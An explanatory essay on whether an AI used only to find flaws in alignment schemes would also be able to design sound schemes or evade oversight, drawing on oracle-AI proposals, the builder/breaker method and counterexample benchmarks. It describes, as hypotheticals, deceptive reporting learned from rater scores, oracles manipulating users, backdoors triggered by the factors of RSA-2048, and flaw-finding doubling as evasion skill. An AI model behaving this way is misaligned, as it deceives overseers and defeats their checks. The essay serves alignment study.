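# Whether an AI that finds flaws in alignment schemes could also design sound ones or evade oversight

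## The proposal to use an AI only as a critic of alignment schemes

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Paul Christiano described an aligned AI on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one that tries to do what you want it to do. The problem is hard partly because modern systems learn their behaviour from data, so developers don't write it line by line and can't simply inspect the system afterwards to see what it has learned. An alignment scheme is a proposed method for aligning an AI system, together with a claim about when the method works. A simple example is "Train the model on this data, in this way, and it will answer questions of this type honestly."

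An alignment scheme is sound if the claim made for its method holds in every case the claim covers, including cases nobody has thought of. A flaw is a covered case in which the scheme fails, and a counterexample is a description of a flaw specific enough for someone else to check. Because a single flaw disproves the claim and a long run of successes doesn't prove it, looking for flaws is a large part of alignment research. Some people have suggested giving only that part to a powerful AI.

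The proposed critic is usually an oracle, a system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place. An oracle is attractive because it can affect the world only through the person who reads its answers, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out. However, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) warns that most oracles would have a motive to gain control by manipulating their users through the content of their answers, and that a very intelligent one might be good at it.

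If people ask the oracle for a complete alignment scheme, they get a long technical document from a system they do not yet trust, and the next step is to build a powerful AI from it. A document with a planted or accidental defect could look just as convincing as one without. If they ask for objections instead, they write the scheme themselves, the oracle replies with a case in which the scheme fails, and they check that case.

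### A round of criticism, worked through

Suppose a company has an AI model that maintains its computer systems overnight and reports each morning on what it did. To make the reports truthful, the company's engineers propose having human raters score them for accuracy and usefulness, then training the model to score well. They claim that the resulting model will report truthfully on every job within its duties, because raters dislike falsehoods and will mark them down.

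The oracle receives written descriptions of what the raters see and how the scores feed into training, along with the written claim and the reasoning behind it. Its only instruction is to describe a case that the claim covers but in which the scheme fails. It has no access to the model or to the company's machines.

A model is backing up a customer database overnight when the copying stops halfway, leaving a file of plausible size. The raters see only the model's morning report and a list of files. They give a high score to a report that the backup succeeded, because it fits the list, and a lower score to an honest report of the failure, because they penalise the failed job. Training on these scores therefore favours the false report.

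The engineers can test the oracle's counterexample themselves. They can stage a half-finished backup, write an honest report and a false one by hand, give both to raters who do not know which is true, and compare the scores. If the honest report scores higher, the counterexample has failed and the scheme survives for now. If the false report scores higher, the claim is wrong as it stands, and the engineers might narrow it to jobs whose results the raters can inspect, or change the method, for instance by having raters open a sample of the backup files. They then give the revised scheme to the oracle, which may reply with a new counterexample, such as a file that opens normally but contains last month's data. The oracle never suggests opening the files or any other repair.

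The oracle may also report no flaws. The scheme could then be sound, or the oracle could have missed a flaw or found one and concealed it.

Alignment researchers already propose schemes and look for flaws in each other's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the role that proposes schemes the builder and the role that looks for flaws the breaker, and one person can play both. Its running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by the camera footage it is predicted to produce. That footage would look fine even if the diamond had been replaced with a fake.

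The builder first proposes adding a "reporter" to the model, a component that answers questions about what is actually happening in the vault. People train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the right answer, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. The breaker responds by describing a reporter that predicts what a human would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases the human is right, so this reporter gives the same answers as an honest one and the training data cannot distinguish them. In the hard cases it reports that the diamond is still there when it is gone. The backup example fails in much the same way, because its scores reward whatever looks true to the rater.

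In each round of the game, the breaker gives a test case, the builder says what the scheme should produce in it, and the breaker describes something bad that training could produce instead. The builder may then ask for more detail and look for contradictions in the scenario. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The breaker does not have to show that the failure is likely, because Christiano and colleagues want schemes that work in the worst case. One plausible failure is enough to make the builder start again. Christiano's essay *My research methodology* describes the same back-and-forth as his ordinary way of working. Its first example is also a scheme that relies on human evaluations, and the failure is a plan to covertly gather resources and use them to stage a convincing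 fiction for the cameras.

A breaker-only oracle would be an AI allowed only to report flaws in alignment schemes that others have written.

### Where the idea comes from

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 journal article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is the standard early treatment of oracles and covers their control in general. It considers physical isolation (or "boxing"), limits on the form of the answers, such as allowing only yes or no, and resetting the system after each question so that it cannot manipulate its users over a long series of answers. It also considers which questions are safe to ask an oracle, and the critic proposal belongs to that part of the discussion. The article is not especially reassuring about the other controls. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) sums up its argument as being that isolation does not guarantee much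 if the oracle's aims differ from its users'.

Five years later, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs meant to remove the motive or the means for manipulation. A counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. A low-bandwidth oracle can convey only a little information, for example by picking one item from a list that people have written. Picking from a list of 64 items conveys six bits.

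Both designs left open which questions would be useful to ask. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for suggestions, including $350 for the best question to each kind of oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, a forum user called William_S was one of two joint winners in the low-bandwidth category, with a proposal to have the oracle criticise plans.

His version is narrower than the one in the backup example. People start with a plan for building an aligned AI and list lines of thought that might expose problems in it. The oracle only picks one line from the list and writes no criticism itself. People pick another line at random, spend a fixed period on both, and judge which was more useful, giving most credit to a line of thought that uncovers a fatal problem. The oracle gets its reward if its pick wins. Another entry asked for the location and type of the most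 serious bug in a piece of software, and its author noted that the answer could help attackers as well as defenders.

The idea returned in 2022 in a less exotic form. Ought, a research organisation, was collecting tasks in which AI might help alignment researchers, and its *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered $200 to $2,000 for each contribution. People disagreed about whether AI could help substantially before it became transformative. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who favoured automating alignment research, thought it could.

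One contributor proposed training language models to spot hidden errors in past writing on alignment. Given a text, the model would describe a shaky inference, a questionable assumption or an implication the author had missed. One sample passage is a warning about "inner alignment failures", in which a system ends up with goals other than the ones its training was meant to instil. The passage's example is human beings, whose values have drifted far from anything evolution selected for. The sample answer is that if human values came from such a failure, then preventing these failures in AI means preventing the process that gave people their values.

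The contributor expected the task to be very hard for the language models of the day, though much easier than making original progress on alignment, and thought one real discovery would justify reading through thousands of false alarms. The proposal needs only an ordinary language model and some training examples, not a superintelligence in a box like Bostrom's. Testing such critics is now routine research. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), for instance, measured how well leading models criticise flawed reasoning and found that they varied a good deal.

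### Four premises

Put together from these sources, the case for thinking a breaker-only oracle safe has four premises.

1. Criticism needs less ability than design. If so, developers can use a critic that is too weak to produce a sound scheme of its own, and perhaps too weak to be very dangerous. The contributor to Ought's collection held a version of this view. Christiano makes a neighbouring point in *My research methodology*, that it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm fails than to say how it will behave in practice. (His comparison is with predicting behaviour, so it does not quite say that breaking is easier than building.)

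2. People can check a counterexample. The engineers tested the backup story with two reports and some raters, and the result did not depend on the oracle's honesty. This premise is an answer to a particular fear, which *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* spells out: an oracle could give answers that are hard to verify and use them to carry through a complicated plan without its user's knowledge.

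3. A critic has little influence over what gets built. People write the scheme, and people decide what to change when it fails. In the backup example the oracle contributes one paragraph, which the engineers are free to throw away. In William_S's version it contributes a choice from somebody else's list.

4. Knowing a weakness is different from being able to use it. The oracle that described the false backup report has no backups to run and no raters to please. A system that wanted to exploit the weakness would need a job in which the weakness arises, and it would also have to recognise the right moment and keep its later reports consistent with the lie.

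The case for using an AI only as a critic could survive without either the premise that the AI is weak or the premise that people can check its answers. A critic as capable as any designer might still be tolerable if people could check everything it told them. People might also accept answers that are hard to check if the critic were too weak to plan anything with them. Losing both premises would be worse, because people would then have to trust a strong system's answers without being able to check them.

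### Two doubts

One doubt is that finding flaws that are hard to find takes the same understanding as designing a sound scheme. The doubt concerns schemes that have been through many rounds of review, where the remaining flaws are ones that capable builders looked for and missed. Almost anyone could find the hole in the backup scheme, so finding it shows little about whether they could design a better one.

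One claim is that nobody could find those remaining flaws without the understanding needed to design a sound scheme. A separate claim is that any AI people actually build that is good enough to find the flaws would also be able to design sound schemes, whether or not one skill requires the other. Similarly, most people who can read French can also speak some because they learned both in the same classes, even though reading doesn't require speaking. If only the second claim is true, developers could try to train a critic that can't design sound schemes. If the first is true, no choice of training data will produce a good critic that lacks the understanding needed for design. Even then, the critic might be unable to design a sound scheme, since design may also require something else, such as inventing a new method.

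The other doubt concerns oversight, the tests, monitoring and human review that people use to detect and correct an AI's bad behaviour. Many alignment schemes consist largely of oversight, and a counterexample to such a scheme describes behaviour that gets past it. The paragraph about the backup shows the engineers what to fix, but it would also show a dishonest model which lie to tell. Skill at finding weaknesses in oversight may therefore be skill at evasion, which here means acting against the overseers' intentions without being detected or stopped. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* raises a similar difficulty about oracles in general, asking what should happen when advice given to a defender is also enough to mount an attack. Here too, even if evasion takes no more understanding than criticism, it does not follow that a system trained as a critic would be good at both.

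Both doubts are about what the oracle could do. Whether it would try is a separate question, since an AI might know how to fool the raters and never do it. Willingness also affects the criticism, because an oracle that can find a serious flaw may say nothing about it, or report only a trivial one. A weak critic was appealing partly because it could do little harm, so people would not need to know what it wanted. If either doubt is right, a good critic will not be that weak, and people will have to rely on their own checking or find out what the oracle wants, which is the problem the alignment schemes were meant to solve.

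## What a critic must understand to find a flaw

The belief that a critic can be weaker than a designer starts from the logic of the two jobs. A breaker has to show that some covered case defeats the scheme in front of it. A builder has to find a scheme that no covered case defeats. If F(s, c) stands for "scheme s fails in case c", the breaker receives a scheme s and has to show that

∃c F(s, c),

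where ∃ means "there is". The builder has to find a scheme s such that

∀c ¬F(s, c),

where ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not".

The oracle in the backup example needed to know only how one kind of job can go wrong and how the raters would score the report on it. It didn't need to know anything about software updates, password resets or the model's other overnight jobs, although the engineers' claim covered all of them.

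In *My research methodology*, Christiano wants a training method that keeps an AI from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, regardless of what neural networks learn and how they generalise to new situations. The builder therefore needs a method that works under every plausible answer to questions researchers haven't settled, while the breaker can pick whichever answer fits its story of how the method fails.

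This doesn't settle how hard either job is. Trying a combination on a lock takes seconds, but finding the right one may take weeks. Some "for every" claims are also easy to prove. A program that doubles a whole number and prints the result never prints an odd number, and we can see that without trying every number. Builders choose which scheme to defend, so they can look for one that is similarly easy to prove sound, whereas a breaker has to take the scheme it gets. But the scheme must also be useful, which limits the builders' choice. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post from research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, counts a model that does nothing interesting as behaving "acceptably", so it requires good performance separately.

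Computer scientists have an exact version of the comparison between finding a flaw and designing a sound scheme. They put a question in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does this scheme have a flaw?" is in NP if each case can be written down briefly and a computer can quickly tell whether the scheme fails in it. Under the same conditions, "Is there a sound scheme of at most this length?" is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level up, because a "yes" answer means that there is a scheme that works for every case. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains harder questions than NP does, although nobody has proved it. Alignment schemes may well not meet these conditions, because telling whether a powerful AI has failed can be the difficult part.

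The breaker's advantage also depends on how many flaws are left. Suppose a scheme covers 10,000 cases, 100 of them are flaws, and a breaker checks the cases in random order. On average, it finds its first flaw after about 99 cases. If builders have repaired all but one flaw, it needs about 5,000. If they have repaired them all, it must check all 10,000 to confirm that none are left, which is the same checking a builder would need to do to prove the scheme sound. Real breakers don't search at random, and nobody could list the cases an alignment scheme covers. But a real breaker can also stop at the first flaw it finds, and each repair makes a first flaw harder to find.

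A breaker may also be asked how likely each failure is, so that a company can decide what to fix first. *Relaxed adversarial training* splits that estimate into the chance that the triggering situation comes up in use and the chance that the model misbehaves if it does. If those chances are 10% and 50%, the risk is 5%. The breaker needs a good picture of the world in which the model will work to estimate the first chance. For the second, it needs to know how the model would act in a situation that the breaker may be unable to stage.

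### Some flaws, most flaws, or a flaw whenever there is one

How much a breaker must understand depends on how much people expect it to find.

| What the breaker must model | To find some flaws | To catch most flawed schemes | To be complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme's claim | One case that it plainly covers | Its whole range, including unusual cases | Its exact boundary |
| The training process | One way in which it rewards bad behaviour | The main kinds of system it could produce | Every kind of system it could produce |
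| The strategies open to the trained system | One, often familiar from earlier schemes | Most of those a capable system would think of | All of them, including ones new to everybody |
| The overseers' limits | One thing they cannot see or tend to misjudge | Their regular mistakes, and how several checks can fail together | Anything that could get past them |

A breaker that only has to find some flaws can rely on a few questions that have worked before. One is what the people who score the model cannot see. Asking this is enough to break the backup scheme and is much of what is needed to break the first proposal for the diamond vault. A critic could learn to ask it from a collection of past failures without knowing what a sound scheme would look like.

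The goal of catching most flawed schemes is vague, because the share a breaker catches depends on how many flaws the schemes have. A breaker with a 50% chance of spotting each flaw, independently of the others, will find at least one flaw in 99.9% of schemes that have ten, but in only half of schemes that have one. First drafts tend to have many flaws, so this breaker would look very good if it were tested only on them.

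After many rounds of review, the remaining flaws are in places where the builders misunderstood something, perhaps what training produces or what the raters fail to notice. To find such a flaw, a breaker has to understand that point better than the builders did, but not everything else. Someone who knew little about training but had spent years studying how raters go wrong might find a flaw the builders missed. A group of narrow specialists could perhaps catch most flawed schemes even if none of them could design a sound one. They would struggle with flaws that involve several parts of a scheme at once, such as a strategy that training produces only rarely and that gets past only one of the checks. A breaker that could find most of those would already need much of a builder's understanding.

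A complete breaker needs all of a designer's judgement. Given any scheme, it can tell whether the scheme is sound, because it reports a flaw if there is one and otherwise stays silent. It may still lack a way of coming up with promising schemes to judge. (Exhaustive search can take the place of understanding in small problems. A program can try every state of a simple circuit and catch every fault without any theory of circuits. That won't work when nobody can list the cases.)

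No breaker can be complete for every possible scheme. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, concerns properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. A breaker that could recognise a failure when it reached one would still find any flaw eventually if it kept working through every possible case. But not having found a flaw yet would never prove the scheme sound, since the next case might be a failure. The theorem still allows a breaker to be complete for some restricted family of schemes, and builders are free to stay within that family.

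### Flaws that nobody can exhibit

A scheme can have a flaw even if no breaker could produce a case in which it fails. *Relaxed adversarial training* repeats an example from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless its input contains those two primes. The model can easily check for them by multiplying two numbers, but testers who wanted to trigger the bad behaviour would have to factor RSA-2048. Somebody will probably factor it one day, and the model will misbehave when the factors appear in its input.

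People can be sure that such an input exists because they know that RSA-2048 is not prime. They can know this without knowing its factors, because there are tests for it. For example, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, dividing 2¹⁴ = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding the factors 3 and 5. Similarly, a breaker might have good grounds for saying that a scheme has a flaw but be unable to produce a case where it fails.

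Christiano's remedy is to let the breaker describe a situation without producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls such a description a pseudo-input and sets two conditions on which ones to allow. It must be easy for a good model to behave acceptably under every allowed description, and easy for a breaker to find one under which a bad model misbehaves. The first condition rules out "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the description includes the failure and no model could pass.

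This counterexample would be harder for the engineers to test than the backup report. If they could find where the model stores RSA-2048, they might replace it with 15, show the model 3 and 5, and watch what it does. This would require tools for reading the inside of a neural network, and *Relaxed adversarial training* adds that the tools would have to work on a model that is trying to fool them. People can therefore check this kind of counterexample only if they can already do some of the most difficult things in alignment research.

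The same trick works with any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. A model could misbehave only when its input indicates that a certain date has passed. The trigger could also be something that may not exist. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and mathematicians don't know whether any odd number is perfect. If a model will misbehave only when shown an odd perfect number with its prime factors, nobody knows whether the scheme that produced it has a flaw.

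A breaker can't think of every strange condition. *Relaxed adversarial training* argues that it needs to consider only the ones that make a difference to the model. It could identify those if it were an "amplified" version of the same model, with extra resources such as human help, because it should then know everything the model knows. The post presents this as a hope about how such a system would work. The approach also wouldn't suit anyone who wanted a weak critic, because the breaker would have to be more capable than the system it was examining. A less capable breaker with very good tools might still find the condition by inspecting the network.

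### What silence proves

When a breaker reports nothing, people have no counterexample to test and have to rely on how often it catches flaws.

Suppose that 30% of the schemes people submit are sound, and that the breaker catches 90% of the flawed ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 schemes, 300 are sound and 700 are flawed. The breaker objects to 630 of the flawed schemes and misses 70, so it is silent on 370 schemes in total, of which 300 are sound. In symbols,

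P(sound | silence) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81.

When the critic finds no flaw, the chance that a scheme is sound rises from 30% to 81%. But about one in five schemes that pass is still flawed, and the plan is to build a powerful AI from one of them.

How much a second pass helps depends on how many of the first pass's blind spots it shares. If it is independent, a flawed scheme that got past the first breaker is no more likely than any other flawed scheme to get past the second. The second pass then catches 63 of the remaining 70, leaving 7, and the chance that a surviving scheme is sound rises from 81% to 300/307, or about 98%. If it has the same blind spots, it misses all 70 and the chance stays at 81%. If it catches half of them, the chance rises to about 90%. The same model asked a differently worded question may have nearly the same blind spots, and two models that learned from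 the same papers could share many of them.

The 90% is doubtful. If it was measured on rough drafts, and the breaker catches only half of the flawed schemes among polished ones, then its failure to find a flaw raises the chance that a polished scheme is sound from 30% to only 46%. Developers could plant flaws in schemes and count how many the breaker finds, but they can plant only flaws that someone already knows how to write. They would learn less about the flaws nobody has thought of, which are the ones they most want the breaker to catch.

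The absence of objections also means little if few people have looked for flaws. Judging by what was public, Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, feared that Christiano's approach looked more promising than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute only because it had received less criticism. He estimated that there was at most a tenth as much online discussion of Christiano's approach.

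Revising a scheme until the breaker finds no flaw can make passing its review weaker evidence that the scheme is sound. If each revision were a fresh attempt, as likely to be sound as any other, a scheme that passed would still have an 81% chance of being sound. But builders learn from the breaker's objections, and some of what they learn may be how to write schemes whose flaws it misses. If its catch rate on the revised schemes fell to 40%, a scheme that passed would have about a 42% chance of being sound.

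People who test the finished model face a similar calculation. *Relaxed adversarial training* considers a model with a fixed, unknown chance of misbehaving on each job, and starts by treating every value of that chance as equally likely. If the model behaves well on m test jobs, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in the next n jobs is n / (m + n + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 jobs and about 50% over the next million. The formula also assumes that the later jobs are just like the tests. A model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 would pass any number of tests before those factors appeared.

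### Whether judging is easier than designing

A general principle behind the critic proposal is that evaluation is easier than generation. Jan Leike argued for this principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay from when ChatGPT was new. In his somewhat different plan, an AI would do much of the alignment research and people would concentrate on judging it. If he is right about the principle, it would help both plans.

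His evidence comes from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check and hard to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Leike used the same examples from sport and shopping in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and granted that there are exceptions. The essay also discusses peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

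Chance alone could account for much of the 77% agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, because two committees with the same blind spots could accept the same flawed paper. The smartphone example is weak for a different reason. Owners soon notice that a phone is bad, but a serious flaw in an alignment scheme might not show until it was too late. Leike's own example of dietary supplements seems closer. Buyers can't tell without a laboratory whether a pill contains what the label lists, and he noted that poor products often flood such markets.

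Leike acknowledged that the principle has limits. It is harder to recognise a forged signature than to write your own. Flaws hidden on purpose may be much harder to find than accidental ones. For instance, a malicious AI could plant a secret weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, Leike thought it might be easier for them to do the builder's job and rewrite it from scratch than to find what is wrong with it.

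In the strong version of the principle, people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones without help, or can at least avoid accepting any bad ones. Rejecting some good ones would matter less, since an AI could always produce more. In the weak version, which Leike's essay relies on, people with AI help are better at judging proposals than a similarly capable AI is at producing them. A breaker is one form of AI help, so the weak version partly assumes that good breakers are possible.

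One objection to both versions is that an AI trying to win a reviewer's approval may produce proposals that are convincing but unsound. Suppose that only one in a thousand of the proposals that would convince the reviewer is sound. An AI that searches for convincing proposals, with no preference for sound ones, will then produce an unsound one 999 times out of 1,000. A better reviewer would improve those odds, but on this view the problem remains until the reviewer is almost perfect. Leike conceded part of this. He expected that any measure of alignment research, if people optimised for it hard enough, would reward work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, though he thought such measures could still be useful for a while.

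A common reply is that the same arithmetic would also rule out trusting human researchers, who can write convincing nonsense too. Human researchers mostly try to find something that works and then explain it, rather than picking at random from all the possible convincing documents. Reviewers are also harder to fool when they take months and have well-informed critics to help them, and at some point doing good work may be the easier way to pass. The comparison with people is limited, however, because readers know roughly how human researchers think, and the researchers can examine their own reasoning. An AI's account of its reasoning might be another document written to convince.

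In the critic proposal, people write the schemes, so the AI isn't searching for convincing ones. The pressure to be convincing can still arise if the builders keep revising until the breaker stops objecting, or it can arise from the breaker's training. A breaker that is rewarded whenever people accept an objection will learn to make objections that people accept, whether or not they are true. Tests like the one with the two backup reports would catch many of the false ones, but people could not as easily test an objection about RSA-2048.

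Leike argued that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, even a human researcher who found a solution would be unable to convince the others. It seems at least as likely that people would be convinced too easily. An informal argument can look good for years before someone notices a flaw, as has often happened in philosophy and cryptography. Writing the argument as formal mathematics helps only in part, because someone still has to judge informally whether the mathematical terms match what people care about.

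Cryptography also shows that judging a design can take much of the knowledge needed to create one. Nobody has proved that AES, a standard encryption method, is secure. People trust it because specialists have attacked it for decades without finding a practical way to break it. Learning which kinds of attack to worry about may well have taken more work than designing AES once those attacks were known. If someone discovered how to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, designing one might be fairly easy by comparison. Even so, following an attack that somebody else has found is far easier than finding it. This supports the idea that people can check a breaker's counterexamples, but gives much less support to the idea that a weak breaker could find them.

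Leike's answer to a related puzzle suggests another way to use a critic. Suppose an AI writes code that works only if a certain number is prime, but offers no evidence that it is. A critic can point out that the evidence is missing without having to find a factor, and people can throw the code away. Applied to alignment schemes, this would mean rejecting any scheme whose safety argument has a gap, even if nobody could describe a case in which the scheme fails. A breaker would then need to understand the argument for the scheme, but could know much less about what the trained system might do. People would reject some sound schemes this way, and they would have to reject every scheme if none yet has an argument without gaps.

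## Whether models that solve problems can also refute wrong answers

Whether an AI that is good at finding flaws would also be good at design depends partly on the systems people build. Researchers can measure both skills in language models on the same kind of problem. They ask a model to solve a problem, then give it someone else's wrong solution and ask for a case in which that solution fails.

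Early work relied on people to judge the models' criticism. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries and found that the criticism helped readers notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. Later studies use tasks where a computer can check a counterexample by running a program or verifying a proof, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing an objection sounds.

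### Contest programs with subtle mistakes

A programming contest problem specifies exactly what input a program will receive and what it must output. Suppose the input is a set of coin values and an amount, and the program must output the smallest number of coins that add up to that amount. A contestant writes a program that always takes the largest coin that still fits. This works for euro coins, but with coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, it picks 4 + 1 + 1 and outputs three, when the correct answer is two (3 + 3). We can check this counterexample just by running the contestant's program and a correct one on the same input and comparing the outputs.

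Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, built a benchmark called REFUTE from real mistakes of this kind. They started with 647 problems from recent contests on Codeforces, a programming competition website. They dropped 152 for which they couldn't simply compare two outputs, for instance because several answers were correct, and another 92 that were too easy. For each of the remaining 403 problems, they picked one incorrect program, preferring ones that had passed all the official tests before another contestant found an input that broke them.

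They then removed 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute, and another 21 whose programmers had planted a failure, perhaps as bait for rivals. These 21 gave a wrong output only if one unlikely number appeared in the input, much like the model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Unlike the model's trigger, the trick in these programs was easy for a human expert to spot in the code. That left 324 programs.

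Each model received a problem and a wrong program, and had to write code that prints an input on which the program fails. A script checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules. The attempt succeeded if the wrong program and the official solution gave different outputs. The best model, OpenAI's early-2025 reasoning model o3-mini (high), refuted about 9% of the programs, although, based on its contest rating, it was expected to solve about 48% of the problems from scratch.

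The 48% is an estimate. Sinha and colleagues took the model's reported rating r and each problem's difficulty rating p, and used the standard rating formula for the chance of success:

1 / (1 + 10^((p − r)/400)).

With a rating of 2130, o3-mini has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2130 and about a 9% chance of solving one rated 2530. The estimated solve rate would have to be about five times too high to explain the whole gap between solving and refuting. A bigger concern is that the wrong programs were included because they were hard to break, whereas the only problems removed for their difficulty were easy ones. This selection may explain some of the gap.

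Sinha and colleagues also showed the models the official solution, to test whether they had failed to refute programs because they didn't know the right answer. The success rate of o3-mini rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, or about two more programs out of 324. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, did slightly worse with the solution than without it. The coin example suggests why the solution might not help much. A correct program gives the right answer for every set of coins, but it doesn't show which coins the wrong program fails on, such as 1, 3 and 4. To think of those, it helps to notice that the wrong program works only if taking the largest coin is always safe.

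A correct solution was more useful when models could test guesses against it. In one experiment, models wrote code to generate many inputs, along with a slow but simple solver, and searched for an input on which the solver and the wrong program disagreed. In about 30% of cases, this produced a false counterexample because the model's solver was wrong, so some failures to refute a program came from failing to solve the problem. When Sinha and colleagues let the search use the official solution instead, the success rate at least doubled for all three models with reported results. For DeepSeek-V3, it rose from 4.0% to 15.1%.

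Sinha and colleagues also looked at which programs the two best models broke. They found no clear relationship with the difficulty of the problem, the skill of the programmer or the number of tests the program had passed. If refuting a program took the same ability as solving the problem, wrong programs for harder problems should have been harder to break. But the models succeeded so rarely that a moderate relationship might not have shown up.

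### Programs that passed weak tests

In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate breaker around a language model. It can run the program it is attacking, do calculations in Python, revise a failed attempt, and generate very large or extreme inputs. It also has a special method for programs that rely on hashing, which compares long pieces of data by short codes. It targets programs that passed the tests in a public dataset but failed the stricter official ones.

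Shi and colleagues tried several models in this setup and also measured how many contest problems they solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Problems solved | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 61.9% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 51.0% | 10.0% |

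The models that were best and worst at solving problems were also the best and worst at breaking programs. But GPT-5-Mini broke far more programs than Gemini-3.0-Flash, although the two solved almost the same share of problems. This may be because GPT-5-Mini was better at using the tools. However, when Shi and colleagues removed the tools and steps one at a time, its success rate never fell below 46.6%, so no single tool or step explains its lead.

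The effect of reasoning is harder to interpret. When Shi and colleagues turned it off, the share of programs DeepSeek V3.2 broke fell from 64.8% to 23.8%, while the share of problems it solved fell only from 83.3% to 61.9%. These drops suggest that refuting depends on reasoning much more than solving does, but the failure rates for both slightly more than doubled, from 35.2% to 76.2% for refuting and from 16.7% to 38.1% for solving. The comparison between GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-3.0-Flash is better evidence that skill at refuting can vary separately from skill at solving, because those two models were equally good at solving.

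The counterexamples also helped train a better solver. Shi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write programs for coding contests, rewarding it only when a program passed every test. They trained one version with the dataset's ordinary tests and another with the counterexamples added to those tests. On 287 problems from a different contest site, their reported percentages work out to 122 solved before training, 126 after training with the ordinary tests, and 134 after training with the counterexamples added.

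The gain from the counterexamples was therefore eight problems. The extra tests stopped Qwen3-4B from earning rewards for wrong programs, so a model that is good at finding counterexamples can help developers train a better solver. But because Qwen3-4B never practised refuting anything, the experiment doesn't show that learning to refute makes a model better at solving.

### Why 9% and 65% do not make a trend

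The best result was about 9% in February 2025 and about 65% in February 2026, but the two studies measured different things, so the difference can't be read as a year's improvement.

REFUTE favoured programs that had passed the official tests, and on those its two best models succeeded only about 4% of the time. CodeHacker attacked programs that fail the official tests. REFUTE excluded programs that random inputs could break, whereas CodeHacker used random and extreme inputs as one of its methods. REFUTE counted only wrong answers as failures, while CodeHacker also counted crashes and running out of time or memory, which a very large input may be enough to cause. The studies also used different tools and had no models in common.

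Models may well have become much better at refuting programs over that year, but these numbers can't show how much. Running the 2026 models on REFUTE's 324 programs with the original tools would give a fairer comparison.

### False theorems

In mathematics, a computer can check a counterexample even when there is no program to run. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a counterexample to a false statement and prove in Lean that it works. Lean is a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. For the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, a model might propose the absolute value function, which has a sharp corner at zero. It would then have to prove in Lean that the function is continuous but not differentiable there.

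Their main benchmark has 1,058 problems, which another model translated into Lean from a collection based on textbooks of counterexamples. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 at the first attempt. The best existing model specialised in Lean proofs solved 127, or 12%. Li and colleagues then trained two small models, one to propose counterexamples and the other to prove them, which together solved 222, or 21%. These scores are hard to compare with those for contest programs, because some of the translations contain errors and a model can fail by writing bad Lean even when it has found the right counterexample.

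Few counterexamples were available for training, so Li and colleagues made new problems by removing a condition from a true theorem. For example, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1 if n is an odd prime, but the claim is false without the word "prime", as the earlier case of n = 15 shows. Any counterexample has to violate the missing condition, since otherwise it would refute the original theorem too. Li and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for proving that the condition could fail, even if the models couldn't prove the rest. The method produced about 575,000 candidate problems, although not all of the statements were false.

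*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa et al., 2026) also removes conditions from theorems, but it checks answers with a short Python program, so a model doesn't have to write a proof. Its results include newer commercial models. Six models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families refuted 42% to 58% of 201 false statements on the first attempt.

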